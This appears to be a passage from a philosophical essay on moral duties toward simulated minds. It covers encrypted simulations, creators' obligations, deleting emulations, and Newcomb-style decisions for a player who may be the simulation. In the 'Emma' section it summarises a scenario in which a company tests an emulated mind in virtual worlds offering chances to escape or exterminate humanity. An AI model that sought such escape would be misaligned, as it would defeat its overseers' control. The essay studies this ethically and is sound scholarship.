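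Fischer compares this to a theory of knowledge according to which a man can truly say he knows he has hands only as long as he may ignore the possibility that a demon is deceiving him. Similarly, Fischer thinks common sense is right about the pond in the sense that almost always concerns us. He thinks it is mistaken in a wider sense, but that we have little reason to care about that.

Fischer allows us to ignore people in other worlds without claiming that they matter less. When he does consider them, he counts them equally, which is why the result is indifference. His defence is therefore less secure than Cresswell's, because ignoring these people changes the verdict, and someone who thinks they matter can ask what entitles the woman to ignore them. Fischer's answer is meant for those who share Lewis's moral outlook and already think she may give special weight to the people around her.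 It doesn't solve the problem for a strict utilitarian, who doesn't think she may.

The woman at the pond cannot affect anyone in another world by paying attention to them, but a simulator who ignored the people in his computer could leave someone in pain that he could easily stop.

### Hill's two-boxer at the pond

Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, calls Adams's objection the "Indifference Argument". Hill thinks both sides have been too quick to agree that the woman's act makes no difference. The woman knows that her counterpart will do the opposite of what she does, but she has no influence over that counterpart. Hill compares the woman to a player in Newcomb's problem, whose choice shows what the predictor put in the box but can't change it. The table gives the result for the two children together.

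| | Her counterpart saves the other child | Her counterpart lets the other child drown |
|---|---|---|
| **She saves the child here** | Both live | One lives, one drowns |
| **She lets the child here drown** | One lives, one drowns | Both drown |

One more child lives if the woman jumps in, whatever her counterpart does. Causal decision theorists use the same reasoning to justify taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Lewis also favored taking both boxes, so he could have given this answer, but he never did.

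The other child counts fully in every cell of the table. But her fate is the same in both rows of each column, so it cancels out when we compare the woman's two options, just as *V* did.

The obvious objection is that both children can't live, because if every possibility is real, one of the women must walk on. Heller thinks this inevitability is what matters, whether or not it is causal. Hill replies that two-boxers reject the same reasoning in Newcomb's problem. With a perfect predictor, nobody takes both boxes and finds the million, but two-boxers still say that a player who finds the million would have got $1,000 more by taking both.

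Hill's reply has the drawback of relying on impossible worlds. He needs them to make sense of what would have happened if the woman had acted differently and her counterpart had not, because no possible world contains the whole system of worlds. He also admits that it is mysterious how the two women always act in opposite ways if nothing connects them. He is undecided about Newcomb's problem. Someone who one-boxes because her choice is evidence about what is in the box should take Adams's objection seriously, since saving the child is evidence that another child drowns. In acausal cooperation, by contrast, kindness is evidence that others are kind too.

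None of these replies shows that distance lowers anyone's moral standing. Lewis's comes closest, but it works equally well if people in other worlds matter as much as we do.

### A world that nobody can read

Suppose an operator starts a simulated world with a million inhabitants, encrypts it and destroys the keys. His machine keeps adding and multiplying the encrypted numbers, but he can't tell whether they represent a wedding or a famine.

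Encryption hides what happens inside the simulation from observers but does not change it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *Homomorphic encryption (HE)* that decrypting the result gives exactly what the same computation would have produced on unencrypted data. jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that if digital computers can be conscious, encrypted versions of the same minds can be conscious too. If so, someone could know every physical fact about the machine and still have no practical way of working out what anyone in it was thinking. A commenter, J Bostock, didn't find this surprising, because he saw no reason why knowing the physical state of his brain should make it easy to work out its contents.

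The operator may have more control than he thinks. An online commenter, Livengood, pointed out that computing on encrypted data normally requires a public key, which also lets the operator encrypt new data. He could then add something to the simulation, perhaps an artificial assistant that could examine the world from inside and relieve suffering there. Livengood later found that this depends on the encryption scheme, because some schemes may let a machine continue the computation without letting its owner encrypt anything new. With such a scheme, the operator could still alter the encrypted data at random, but he could not see what he was changing, so the only thing he could usefully decide is whether to keep the machine running.

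| | Another of Lewis's worlds | A remote galaxy | The encrypted simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it part of our world? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone here affect it? | No | No | Yes, mainly by stopping it |
| Did anyone here make it? | No | No | Yes |

That single choice is enough to give him duties. If he keeps the machine running, the inhabitants have whatever future unfolds, which we can again call *V*. If he stops it, they have no future, so *V* appears on only one side of the comparison and no longer cancels out. Unlike us with the remote galaxy, the operator can affect how these people's lives go.

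He doesn't know whether *V* is good or bad. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance that the inhabitants' future is worth 10 units and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. On average it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which favours keeping the machine on. If the bad outcome were −100, the average would be −1, which favours stopping. He can't check either guess. He could run similar worlds without encryption to see how they usually turn out, but that would create more people who might suffer. He also can't rescue the miserable without ending everyone else's lives. And an average leaves out whether the inhabitants want to go on living, which bears on whether deleting them would wrong them.

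Participants in the online discussion of encrypted computations disagreed about what an outsider who finds an encrypted world should do. One proposed replacing it with unencrypted simulations, which use less computing power and so could support more happy people. He also thought that a civilisation that treated its members decently could prove it, so the ones that gave no proof would tend to be the worst. Another participant replied that people who already exist have a stronger claim than people who might replace them, and that a civilisation may not act as most of its members want.

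The argument from secrecy gives our operator no reason to stop the machine. He destroyed the keys himself, so he can't infer anything about how the inhabitants live from their silence. The suggestion that they be replaced is harder for a utilitarian to dismiss, but it would equally favor replacing any happy community whose land could support a larger one.

A third participant imagined that black holes contain universes and that people decide to destroy them because a typical universe probably holds more misery than happiness. Anyone outside our universe could reason the same way about us, and most of us would object that they should have found out more before acting. The operator could have found out more before he destroyed the keys.

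### Before and after the keys are gone

Before he seals the simulation, the operator can do much more for its inhabitants. He can set the starting conditions so that nobody starves, limit how intense pain can become, and check that the program does what he intended. He can also give a copy of the key to a trustee, or leave one channel open for the inhabitants to ask for help or ask him to stop. Either of these would mean the simulation wasn't completely sealed, but being able to help the inhabitants later may be a good reason to leave it that way.

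A similar example from the online discussion is a rocket about to fall into a black hole with people on board. Nobody outside can help them once the rocket crosses the point of no return, but until then people outside can still affect how much they will suffer afterwards. It would be absurd to pack the rocket with faulty heaters on the grounds that its passengers will soon be out of reach.

We can wrong people who do not exist yet. A builder who knowingly installs dangerous wiring wrongs the child it injures twenty years later, even though she was not born when he did the work. The operator can wrong a simulated woman in the same way if he gives her world a disease that will strike three simulated centuries after he has destroyed the keys.

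Once the keys are gone, the operator can't cure her, so he has no duty to cure her then. This does not excuse what he did earlier. A man who burns his savings the night before a debt is due can't pay in the morning, but he has still wronged the lender. Likewise, if the operator promised the inhabitants that he would check on them every year, he broke that promise when he made it impossible to keep.

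Sealing a simulation need not be wrong. If the operator expects thieves to steal the computer and torture the people in it, encryption may be the best protection he can give those people, because a thief who can't read their world will find it hard to do anything to them except turn it off. Whether he was right to destroy the keys depends on what he knew about the world he was sealing and what would probably have happened to its people otherwise.

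After he seals the machine, he still has a few practical duties. If the lives inside are probably good, he should keep the power on and replace failing parts. If he learns that he made a mistake in the starting conditions and that almost everyone inside must be in agony, he has a strong reason to stop the machine. Being unable to see their pain is no excuse, since he now has good evidence of it.

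If he instead sends the machine out of reach on a probe, he gives up even the choice to stop it. If he finds the same mistake in his notes a week later, he can do nothing about it, and he should have checked before the launch.

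## What do people outside a simulation owe those inside it?

The operator who seals a simulated world and the predictor who scans Ana both created the people whose fate they control. If those people are conscious and have the same moral standing as anyone else, a stranger who came across the running computer would owe them roughly what he owes other strangers, but the person who created them may owe them more.

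### Creators and parents

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a man who builds a robot with a fully human mind for $1,000. It costs $10 a month to maintain, and after a couple of years he decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he calls it an ingrate and says it owes him its life and should be thankful for the time it has had.

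They compare him to a couple who raise a happy child for eight years and kill him painlessly on his ninth birthday because they would rather spend the money on a boat. Nobody else can easily take the boy, and the couple would never have had him if they had expected to pay for him until he was eighteen. Neither fact excuses them. By having a child, they took on a responsibility they can't simply give up.

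Schwitzgebel and Garza think that someone who deliberately creates a being with a human mind must support it, or at least give it a fair chance of a satisfactory life. An employer's duties are usually too weak a model. A parent's are closer, but parents can't set their child's normal level of happiness or reverse past events. Someone running a simulated world may be able to do both, as well as cause disasters and raise the dead. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that such a person has the obligations of a god, probably including a duty to prevent needless suffering. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) extends the idea to simpler artificial creatures, whose makers may owe them what an owner owes a pet.

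A creator's duties to simulated beings add to those that the beings' moral standing already creates. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a parent has two reasons not to harm his child: the child's moral status and his relationship to the child. The relationship matters most when help is expensive. A creator can't refuse to support the person he created just because he owns the electricity, although a passer-by may decline to support a stranger for life.

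In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) says that creators must make "fair provisions" for those they create. It is hard to say how much is fair. Parents can usually stop paying when a child grows up and finds work, but a simulated adult can't support herself unless somebody lets her earn money. Her creator's duty could therefore last as long as she does, and anyone who can't afford to support her for that long has a good reason not to create her.

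### Mice in software

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a simpler guide for judging how people treat simulated animals, called the "principle of analogy". An emulation is a simulation that copies the workings of a whole nervous system. According to MercatorNet, the principle is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (Sandberg, 2015) suggests that an experiment too painful for a real mouse may also be too painful for a virtual one.

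A laboratory can apply the principle before anyone has settled what consciousness is. In Britain, as Bostrom notes, every project that experiments on living vertebrates, or on cephalopods such as octopuses, needs a licence. Although the law was not written for software, a committee that can assess an experiment on a mouse could assess one on a simulated mouse in much the same way.

The analogy weakens where software gives a simulator options that a vet lacks. The simulator might be able to block a virtual mouse's pain without disturbing anything else he wants to study. If so, he should meet a stricter standard, because he can't claim, as a laboratory sometimes can, that the pain is unavoidable. Faulty copies of human brains are better compared to injured people. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that early scans of human brains might produce brain-damaged emulations,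 whom we would have a duty to look after.

### Emma

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) give the fullest account of what a simulator might do to a human mind. They imagine a company called OpenMind that combines the brain scans of thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma. Her processing is incoherent at first and later resembles dreaming or psychosis, but eventually she can think at least as well as an ordinary adult. Before selling her labour, OpenMind wants to be sure that she will never turn against humanity, so it puts her in virtual worlds where she seems to have a chance to escape or to exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also deletes many versions of her.

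Bradley and Saad think the act of creating Emma plausibly wrongs her, partly because OpenMind makes her for its own purposes. But people also have children because they want an heir or help on the farm, and a child has little to complain about if his parents then love him, so a selfish motive alone isn't enough to make creating someone wrong. The stronger objection is that OpenMind can foresee enormous harm to Emma, mostly not for her benefit, and creates her anyway.

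The duty not to cause Emma pain needs the least argument. Some suffering is worthwhile for the person who suffers, as when a runner finishes a hard race, but Emma's mostly serves OpenMind. The company also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive them, so a simulator can hurt someone badly without causing her physical pain. If the simulator only wants to portray grief, Bostrom and Shulman think a contented digital actor could permissibly play a bereaved character, provided that the performance doesn't create a second mind that really grieves.

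Deception can be pleasant for the person deceived, as when OpenMind finds that Emma does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. She is still being lied to, and Bradley and Saad argue that one can object to deceiving someone on this scale, mainly for other people's benefit, without thinking that all lying is wrong.

A simulator who only stays silent about the nature of the world is in a better position. In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that people who have always lived in a simulation have mostly true beliefs, because their trees and tables are real objects made of digital processes. If he is right, silence doesn't give them a mass of false beliefs, though the simulator may still owe them an answer if they ask. The simulated Ana can't be reassured in this way. If she remembers arranging to meet a friend for dinner, she won't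 get there, even if Chalmers is right about virtual tables.

Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers and explain the truth afterwards. The predictor could do the same with the simulated Ana. He may need to deceive her to make his prediction, but he has it once she chooses. He could then tell her everything and ask what she wants to happen next, since the prediction doesn't require him to delete her.

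### Pausing and deleting

Pausing a simulation may do no harm. If the predictor stops the program and resumes it a year later from exactly the same state, the simulated Ana's next thought follows her last one and she notices no gap. A simulated town with no outside contact could be paused for a century without anyone inside missing anything. But a simulated person with friends outside could lose a great deal, because her friends would age while she was paused.

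A pause that the simulator never intends to end is effectively deletion. But if he means to resume the simulation, pausing can help him do what he can't yet afford or do safely. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of early artificial minds so they can be compensated later. According to Live Science, it is uncertain whether researchers could store a damaged emulation while they tried to make a better one. Storing the emulation seems defensible if they plan to repair her, but making a healthier version and leaving her in storage would help somebody else.

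Deleting a simulated being may amount to killing it. OpenMind might claim self-defence, since an Emma who turned against humanity could cause a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad answer that the company deleted many versions before they could think clearly enough to threaten anyone, and that even the later ones posed no immediate threat. They compare deleting these versions to assassinating innocent scientists because someone might one day misuse their abilities. They add that OpenMind knowingly created the danger.

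This last point is weaker than it looks. If Emma were about to release a deadly virus, OpenMind should stop her, because the public shouldn't have to die for the company's bad behaviour. But self-defence permits killing only when nothing less will work, and OpenMind can usually pause her instead.

It is also unclear how much a copy loses when it is deleted. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five, each with the same memories. Killing one of them ten minutes later seems less of a tragedy than the death of a unique person. But if an eighty-year-old woman has ten years left and her artificial twin has a thousand, destroying the twin is arguably worse than killing the woman. The simulated Ana resembles both cases, because the original Ana still has nearly all the same memories, but a computer might have kept the simulated Ana alive long after the original died. Schwitzgebel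 and Garza are unsure how to weigh such factors.

Sometimes the simulator fixes the time of deletion in advance. OpenMind develops a way for Emma to divide a problem among copies that exist just long enough to solve their parts and report back. Suppose the original Ana similarly signs a form before the scan, agreeing that her copy will last ten minutes. The simulated Ana remembers signing it. That consent has some moral weight, but a patient who has signed a consent form can still change her mind on the way to the operating theatre. If the simulated Ana knows she is the copy and calmly accepts the arrangement, deletion may not wrong her, but if she doesn't know she is the copy, she has no chance to object.

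If a simulated town ends on Friday because the lease on the computer runs out, and the simulator could easily renew the lease, he is responsible for the deaths. He can't excuse himself by saying that parents also bring people into the world knowing that they will die, because parents can't postpone their child's death indefinitely. But if the only available computer will fail on Friday whatever he does, he is more like a parent who knowingly conceives a child with a fatal illness, and he must ask whether to start the simulation at all.

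### "She would never have existed"

The simulator's best defence is that he has done nobody any harm overall. The predictor can set it out like this:

1. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. Without the prediction run, the simulated Ana would never have existed.
3. Her ten minutes were pleasant enough to be worth having, so existing was no worse for her than never existing.
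4. So the run did not wrong her.

Arguments of this form raise what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem, which he illustrated with Mary's winter child. The simulated Ana can still object to being deleted, since the predictor could leave her running. But he could avoid this objection by building an unstoppable timer into the program before he starts it. He would then have no later decision to make, and could say he gave her a short life when the alternative was none.

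Gregory Kavka tested this kind of defence in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). A couple don't plan to have children, but they live in a society where slavery is legal, and a slaveholder offers them money to produce a child who will be his slave. They accept because they want a yacht. The child would not have existed without the agreement, and we can suppose that even a slave's life is better for him than nothing. The couple arranged everything before he was conceived, just as the predictor set the timer before he started the run. If this defence made the predictor innocent, the couple would be innocent too, and almost nobody thinks they are.

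James Woodward's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) gives a reason to reject the first premise. An airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. The slave child can likewise have a right to freedom that his parents helped to violate, even if his life is worth living.

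The predictor's use of the second premise is also flawed. Mary's winter child could not have been born healthy, because waiting until summer would have produced a different child. But the predictor could have run the same scan without a timer, and the simulated Ana would have lived longer. His only defense is that he was unwilling to create her on those terms, and the couple with the yacht could likewise say that they were unwilling to have their child if they had to keep the child free.

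Some simulators do face Parfit's problem in its original form. If OpenMind could avoid an early Emma's confusion only by combining the scans differently, it might create a different person. Bostrom thinks creators have a reason to choose the possible being whose life will be most worth living. This would count against making the confused Emma when a clear-headed one was possible, but it doesn't explain what complaint the confused Emma has on her own behalf.

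Kavka's solution extends Kant's rule against treating people merely as means so that it also covers creating them. The couple create a child only to get a yacht, and the predictor creates the simulated Ana only to get an answer. Parents who have a second child partly to provide bone marrow for the first needn't break the rule, because they can also want the child for his own sake.

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind can't make up for what it does by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure. They use an example of Schwitzgebel's, in which someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't justify the theft by pointing out that he once helped her get a large pay rise. Pleasure given to a later Emma also doesn't benefit the Emmas OpenMind has already deleted.

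Bostrom and Shulman propose creating minds that are likely to approve of having been created, but say we should avoid creating a miserable mind even if it would approve, because its maker might have engineered the approval. A spacecraft built to want above all to dive into the sun would give its designers permission, but that permission would be weak evidence that they had treated it well. The simulated Ana's opinion would be better evidence, because her values come from the original Ana's ordinary life. She might think ten minutes a fair exchange for a hospital's million dollars, or she might be furious. The predictor can find out only by telling her the truth while she still has time to answer.

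### Is it a further wrong to make her choices idle?

Suppose another simulated woman has ten minutes as pleasant as the simulated Ana's and is then deleted too. Her simulator tells her the truth at the start and lets her spend the time as she likes, so she listens to music. If the simulated Ana has a stronger complaint, pain and lost years can't explain why, because they are the same for both women.

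One obvious difference is the lie. To set it aside, suppose a third woman knows that she is simulated and will soon disappear, and that her choice will determine what the original finds in the box. Her choice still can't affect her own fate, but she might be glad to make it. Asking her to choose when she can't gain from it doesn't seem to wrong her, any more than a lawyer wrongs a dying client by asking her to sign a will.

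The predictor also uses the simulated Ana. A passenger uses a taxi driver without wronging him, because the driver has agreed to the trip. But the simulated Ana can't agree to be fooled, because if she knew enough to agree, she would no longer be fooled. The predictor relies on her honest effort to decide what is best while hiding the decision's purpose from her. She could reasonably resent this even if he never deleted her.

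Being unable to affect their own fate can also be bad for simulated beings because it frustrates what they want. Suppose a simulated man spends every day building a wall for his village, and every night the simulator removes it and edits everyone's memories to hide the loss. The man may enjoy the work, but he wanted the village to have a wall. On views that give weight to people's aims as well as their feelings, the simulator has made his life worse.

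A different objection applies when a choice concerns the chooser's own life. Bradley and Saad hold that Emma is wronged by having no say in the arrangements that govern her. If a simulator holds a vote in a simulated town on whether to keep the computer running after Friday, then ignores the result, the simulator insults the residents, who were already entitled to a real vote.

The simulated Ana's complaint is that the predictor never gave her an effective choice about whether she would be deleted. It doesn't follow that her choice between the boxes should have decided this. Sparing her if she took one box and deleting her if she took two would have been bizarre, and arguably worse. Giving her a box choice that had no effect was a further wrong, mainly because the predictor deceived and used her, and he would still have done so if he gave her a long and happy life afterwards.

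### When nobody knows whether she matters

All this assumes that the simulated Ana has moral standing. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to assign at least a 50% probability that an emulation like Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on present evidence, to assign less than a 1% probability that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's.

Even a 1% chance that the simulated Ana matters can be significant. Suppose the predictor can use either a detailed simulation that is wrong in 1 of 100 cases or a questionnaire that is wrong in 10. If the simulated Ana matters, deleting her deprives her of 40 years of good life, so the expected loss is 40 years multiplied by the probability that she matters. The benefit of using the simulation is a nine-percentage-point reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the harm an error would cause.

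Suppose a wrong prediction in a game for money does as much harm as losing one day of life. The detailed run then saves 0.09 days on average. If the prediction instead guides a medical treatment, and an error would shorten the patient's life by 20 years, the detailed run saves an average of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 years.

| Probability that she matters | Expected loss from the detailed run | Gain in the game | Gain in the medical case |
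|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 years | 0.09 days | 1.8 years |
| 4.5% | 1.8 years | 0.09 days | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 0.09 days | 1.8 years |

In the game, the questionnaire is clearly better even if the probability that the simulated Ana matters is only 1%. In the medical case, the detailed run is better only if that probability is below 4.5%. The predictor could reduce the expected loss by saving her instead of deleting her. If there were a 90% chance that someone would later restart her and give her the 40 years, the loss if she matters would fall to 4 years on average, and the detailed run would be better as long as the probability that she matters was below 45%.

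Someone who thinks she survives in the original would dispute the 40-year figure and put her loss much lower, perhaps at ten minutes of memories. The calculation also leaves out the lie and treats her loss and the patient's gain as interchangeable. Most people don't think a surgeon may kill one healthy person to save five others, even though more people would live. So if the calculated loss exceeds the gain, the predictor has a strong reason not to do the detailed run, but a larger gain wouldn't show that the run is permissible.

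Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend avoiding such calculations where possible. Under their "Excluded Middle Policy", people would create only artificial beings whose moral status is clear. The policy would allow the questionnaire but rule out the detailed simulation as long as experts seriously disagreed about its moral status. They point out that overestimating a machine's moral status can also do harm. If a robot and a human stranger fall overboard, and a passenger saves the robot because it pleads convincingly, the stranger may drown for the sake of a machine that feels nothing.

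### Why good intentions may not be enough

A simulator might accept all these duties and still neglect them when they became inconvenient. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting simulated people therefore depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Simulated people may depend on one person in this way for everything, including their lives, and unlike small children, they may never outgrow that dependence.

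Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man named Balthasar a bargain. The genie will give a frozen embryo a good chance of a decent human life, but will implant a device that lets Balthasar change the person's mood and intelligence, or kill him, by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it if everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. If everyone there is selfish and cruel, making or accepting the offer would be wrong. So whether someone may create a vulnerable person depends largely on how people can be expected to use their power over him.

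The first verdict is debatable. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind, because he lives at the master's discretion. On that view, Balthasar's button is objectionable even if he never presses it. But Chomanski's argument requires only the weaker claim that the danger is much worse among ordinary people, who are neither saints nor monsters.

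Licences, inspections and punishments would help if someone applied them well. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could examine a private computer, report any crime and then forget everything else it saw. Chomanski worries that regulators are as selfish and ignorant as the people they regulate. He notes that several studies found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and that it is hard to tell how well research ethics boards protect human volunteers. He would prefer competition, with simulated people earning money, paying rival agencies to protect them and switching if dissatisfied. They might also choose which country to belong to, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

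Chomanski's proposal could work well for a simulated engineer with a salary, but the simulated Ana has no income, doesn't know she is simulated and will be gone in ten minutes. Like Gauthier's bargain, it gives the least protection to people with nothing to sell. The original person could insist on safeguards before the scan, but a simulated person designed from scratch has no original to do this. For animals, which can't sign contracts, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give people a financial interest in animals being abused, though he thinks further institutions, such as liability insurers, might limit the problem.

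### Threats against simulated people

People who care about simulated beings can be threatened through them. Suppose a criminal creates 1,000 simulated people and says he will torture them for a year unless a government pays him $1 million. If the victims have moral standing, the government has a strong reason to pay. The ransom is $1,000 per victim, a small price for sparing someone a year of torture, and it makes no difference to the victims that the criminal created them to extort money.

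But a government that is known to pay will receive more threats. If creating the simulation costs the criminal $10,000, the threat is profitable whenever the chance of payment is above 1%. A kidnapper who faces costs and risks worth $300,000 needs a chance above 30% for the same demand to be profitable. Even occasional payments could therefore encourage threats against simulated hostages. Paying causes more torture than it prevents if each payment leads criminals to carry out, on average, more than one further threat of the same size.

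Opponents of payment therefore favour a firm policy of refusal. If criminals believe it, they have no reason to create the victims. Supporters of payment can answer that some criminals won't believe it, and that the policy then leaves real people to be tortured in order to discourage other criminals. Their case is strongest when the threat is credible, the payment can stay secret and the criminal is unlikely to try again. It is weaker when nobody can check that the victims exist or that the criminal will stop hurting them once paid.

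Blackmailers can exploit our concern for simulated beings, as they can exploit concern for anyone, and people usually respond by being careful about paying. Some people conclude instead that we should stop caring about simulated beings. By the same reasoning, parents should stop loving their children because kidnappers might take them. Simulated victims would suffer just as much if everyone outside became indifferent to them. Concern for victims can also be a reason to refuse to pay, since a policy of refusal is meant to protect people whom criminals might otherwise create and torture.

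The argument for refusing to pay applies less clearly to a man who runs a painful simulation for his own purposes and then asks for money to stop. He didn't start it to be paid, so a policy of refusal would not have prevented it, and paying him may end the victims' pain. But if such payments became common, others would start painful simulations for the money and claim to have had other reasons. It might be better for the police to seize the computer than for anyone to pay, but they would have to find every copy of the simulation, and he could have sent one abroad in seconds.

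## What should you do if you may be the simulated one?

The simulated Ana may have duties as well as claims on other people, but she doesn't know that she is simulated. Standing in front of the boxes, she remembers arriving at the laboratory that morning. The original Ana has the same memory, sees the same room and thinks the same thoughts, so each can wonder whether the predictor will use her choice to fill the boxes.

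Aaronson thinks neither the player nor her simulation can tell which one she is. A player might pinch herself to prove she is real, but the simulated player would do the same and feel just as sure. He concludes that she should take only the opaque box. If she is the simulation, her choice comes before the predictor fills the original's box, so she doesn't have to believe that she can change the past.

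This argument works only if the simulated player is conscious. If no computation has a mental life, Ana can be sure she is the original because she is having thoughts, and a causal decision theorist should tell her to take both boxes. But she doesn't need to be certain that simulations are conscious, because even a small chance that she is simulated can change what she should do.

Some readers of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a causal theorist can't reason like this without accepting backward causation. A commenter answered that the original and the simulated player are two people making two decisions, each with ordinary effects, and that the player doesn't know which of them she is. The commenter compared her to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

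### How much must she care about the original?

Let *p* be the probability that Ana is the simulation. Let *w* be the value she places on a dollar for the original if she is the simulation, relative to a dollar for herself if she is the original. Suppose money inside the simulation is worthless, and hold the other Ana's choice fixed, as a causal theorist would.

If she is the simulation, taking one box gives the original an extra $1,000,000, which is worth *w* × 1,000,000 to her. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

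*p* × *w* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000.

If she values the original's money as much as her own, *w* is 1, and she should take one box whenever *p* is above 1 in 1,001. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works out the case in which she is equally likely to be the original or the simulated Ana. Taking one box is then worth $499,500 more on average than taking both.

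| Probability that she is the simulation | How much she must value a dollar for the original |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 9.9 cents |
| 10% | More than 0.9 cents |
| 50% | More than 0.1 cents |
| 90% | More than about 0.01 cents |

The probability that she is the simulation can be hard to determine even if she knows exactly how the predictor works. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, he is right only 75% of the time because he first flips a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the box at random, and if it lands tails, he simulates the player. Some philosophers would give tails a probability of 1/2 and split that equally between the original and the simulation, so she has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. Others would count three equally likely positions (the original after heads, the original after tails and the simulation after tails), which makes the chance 1/3. With *w* at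 1, one-boxing is better by $249,250 on the first view and about $332,667 on the second, so she doesn't need to settle the dispute in this case.

The causal argument for one-boxing does require her to care about the original. If she cares only about what happens to herself, *w* is 0, so the left side of the inequality is 0 and one-boxing is never better as long as there is any chance that she is the original.

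*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that a player who knew she was a simulation would try to benefit the real player, and notes that the theory may fail at this assumption. It adds that a designer would want to build this behaviour into an agent. The real player would want her simulation to behave this way, but that doesn't give the simulation a reason to do so.

Aaronson describes the two players as "tethered together" by common interests. This is true before the scan, because there is only one Ana. Afterwards, the original will never remember the simulated Ana's ten minutes, and the simulated Ana will never spend the original's money. If surviving only requires that someone have your memories and character, the simulated Ana might still regard the original's good fortune as her own. Otherwise, if she acts for the original's benefit, she is being generous to another person.

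She doesn't have to be very generous. If she has an even chance of being the simulation, it is enough that she would gladly pay $1 to give a stranger $500. Most people would, so the argument works for them. But it works because they are not entirely selfish, whereas the dispute about Newcomb's problem was supposed to be about how to pursue any aims, selfish or not.

Neal accepts the argument when the predictor is nearly perfect, but it is in tension with his description of the problem. He stipulates that a player doesn't care what any other participant receives. If the original counts as another participant, *w* is 0 and a causal theorist should take both boxes. He could reply that the simulated player wants money for Ana, whichever Ana receives it, but then he is stipulating her concern for the original, and the argument doesn't establish it.

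In a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, the copy is selfish. Dr. Evil is about to attack when his enemies tell him that they have made an exact replica of him and will punish it unless it surrenders. He can't tell whether he is the replica, so he has a reason to surrender to protect himself. If he cared only about the original, as Aaronson's simulated player does, the threat would give him no such reason. Aaronson recognises that accepting both solutions requires finding a difference between the cases. He suggests that nobody has specified what the simulated player in Newcomb's problem gets. She might receive the same reward as the original, or the opposite one, in which case she would be torn between her own interests and the original's.

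### One-boxing without generosity

A functional decision theorist doesn't hold the other Ana's choice fixed, because both choices come from the same procedure. Suppose Ana is completely selfish and wants money only if she will get to spend it. If the procedure's answer is one box, the original gets $1,000,000, and if it is two, she gets $1,000. Ana has a probability of 1 − *p* of being the original, so one-boxing is better for her by

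(1 − *p*) × 999,000.

This is positive whenever *p* is below 1. An updateless player reaches the same answer.

When *p* is one half, the advantage is $499,500, the same figure that Cooper and colleagues obtain for a causal theorist who cares about the original. But the causal theorist takes one box mainly because she might be the simulation and could make the original rich, while the selfish functional theorist does so because she might be the original and could be rich herself. Cooper and colleagues explain that the player in the causal argument influences either the prediction or the final choice, whereas theories like functional decision theory treat her as influencing both.

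A causal theorist will reject the functional argument because the original can't influence a prediction that has already been made. The functional theorist answers that it makes no sense to imagine the procedure shared by the original and the simulation giving two different answers to the same question. They would still disagree even if they agreed on how likely Ana is to be the simulation.

### What is the simulation for?

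The causal argument also requires Ana to guess what the predictor is using the simulation for. If he is simulating her, he lied when he said he had already filled her boxes, so she might wonder what else he has lied about. Perhaps he is preparing a reversed game, in which he rewards the original Ana only if the simulated one takes both boxes.

Suppose she cares about the original as much as herself, has an even chance of being the simulation, and thinks the ordinary game is 60% likely and the reversed one 40% likely. If she is the simulation, one-boxing gains the original 0.6 × 1,000,000 − 0.4 × 1,000,000 = $200,000 on average. Since she may instead be the original, her expected gain from one-boxing is $99,500. If the two games are equally likely, the $200,000 falls to zero and she should take both boxes. She therefore needs some reason to think the ordinary game is more likely. The predictor's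 description of that game is probably enough, since we would expect him to test her on the game he wants to play.

One of Aaronson's readers raised a related worry, that a simulator can always wait for the simulated player to choose and then change what is in her boxes. Aaronson replied that this doesn't matter, because she aims to increase the earnings of the real player, whose boxes behave normally. His reply again assumes that she cares about the original.

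The number of simulations can matter too. Neal shows that if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, a player may do best to choose at random. To illustrate how randomising can help, suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and each Ana has her own source of random numbers. If each takes both boxes with a probability of 1 in 6,000, a majority of the simulations will almost never do so, but the original will occasionally collect an extra $1,000. On average, this policy earns about eight cents more than always taking one box.

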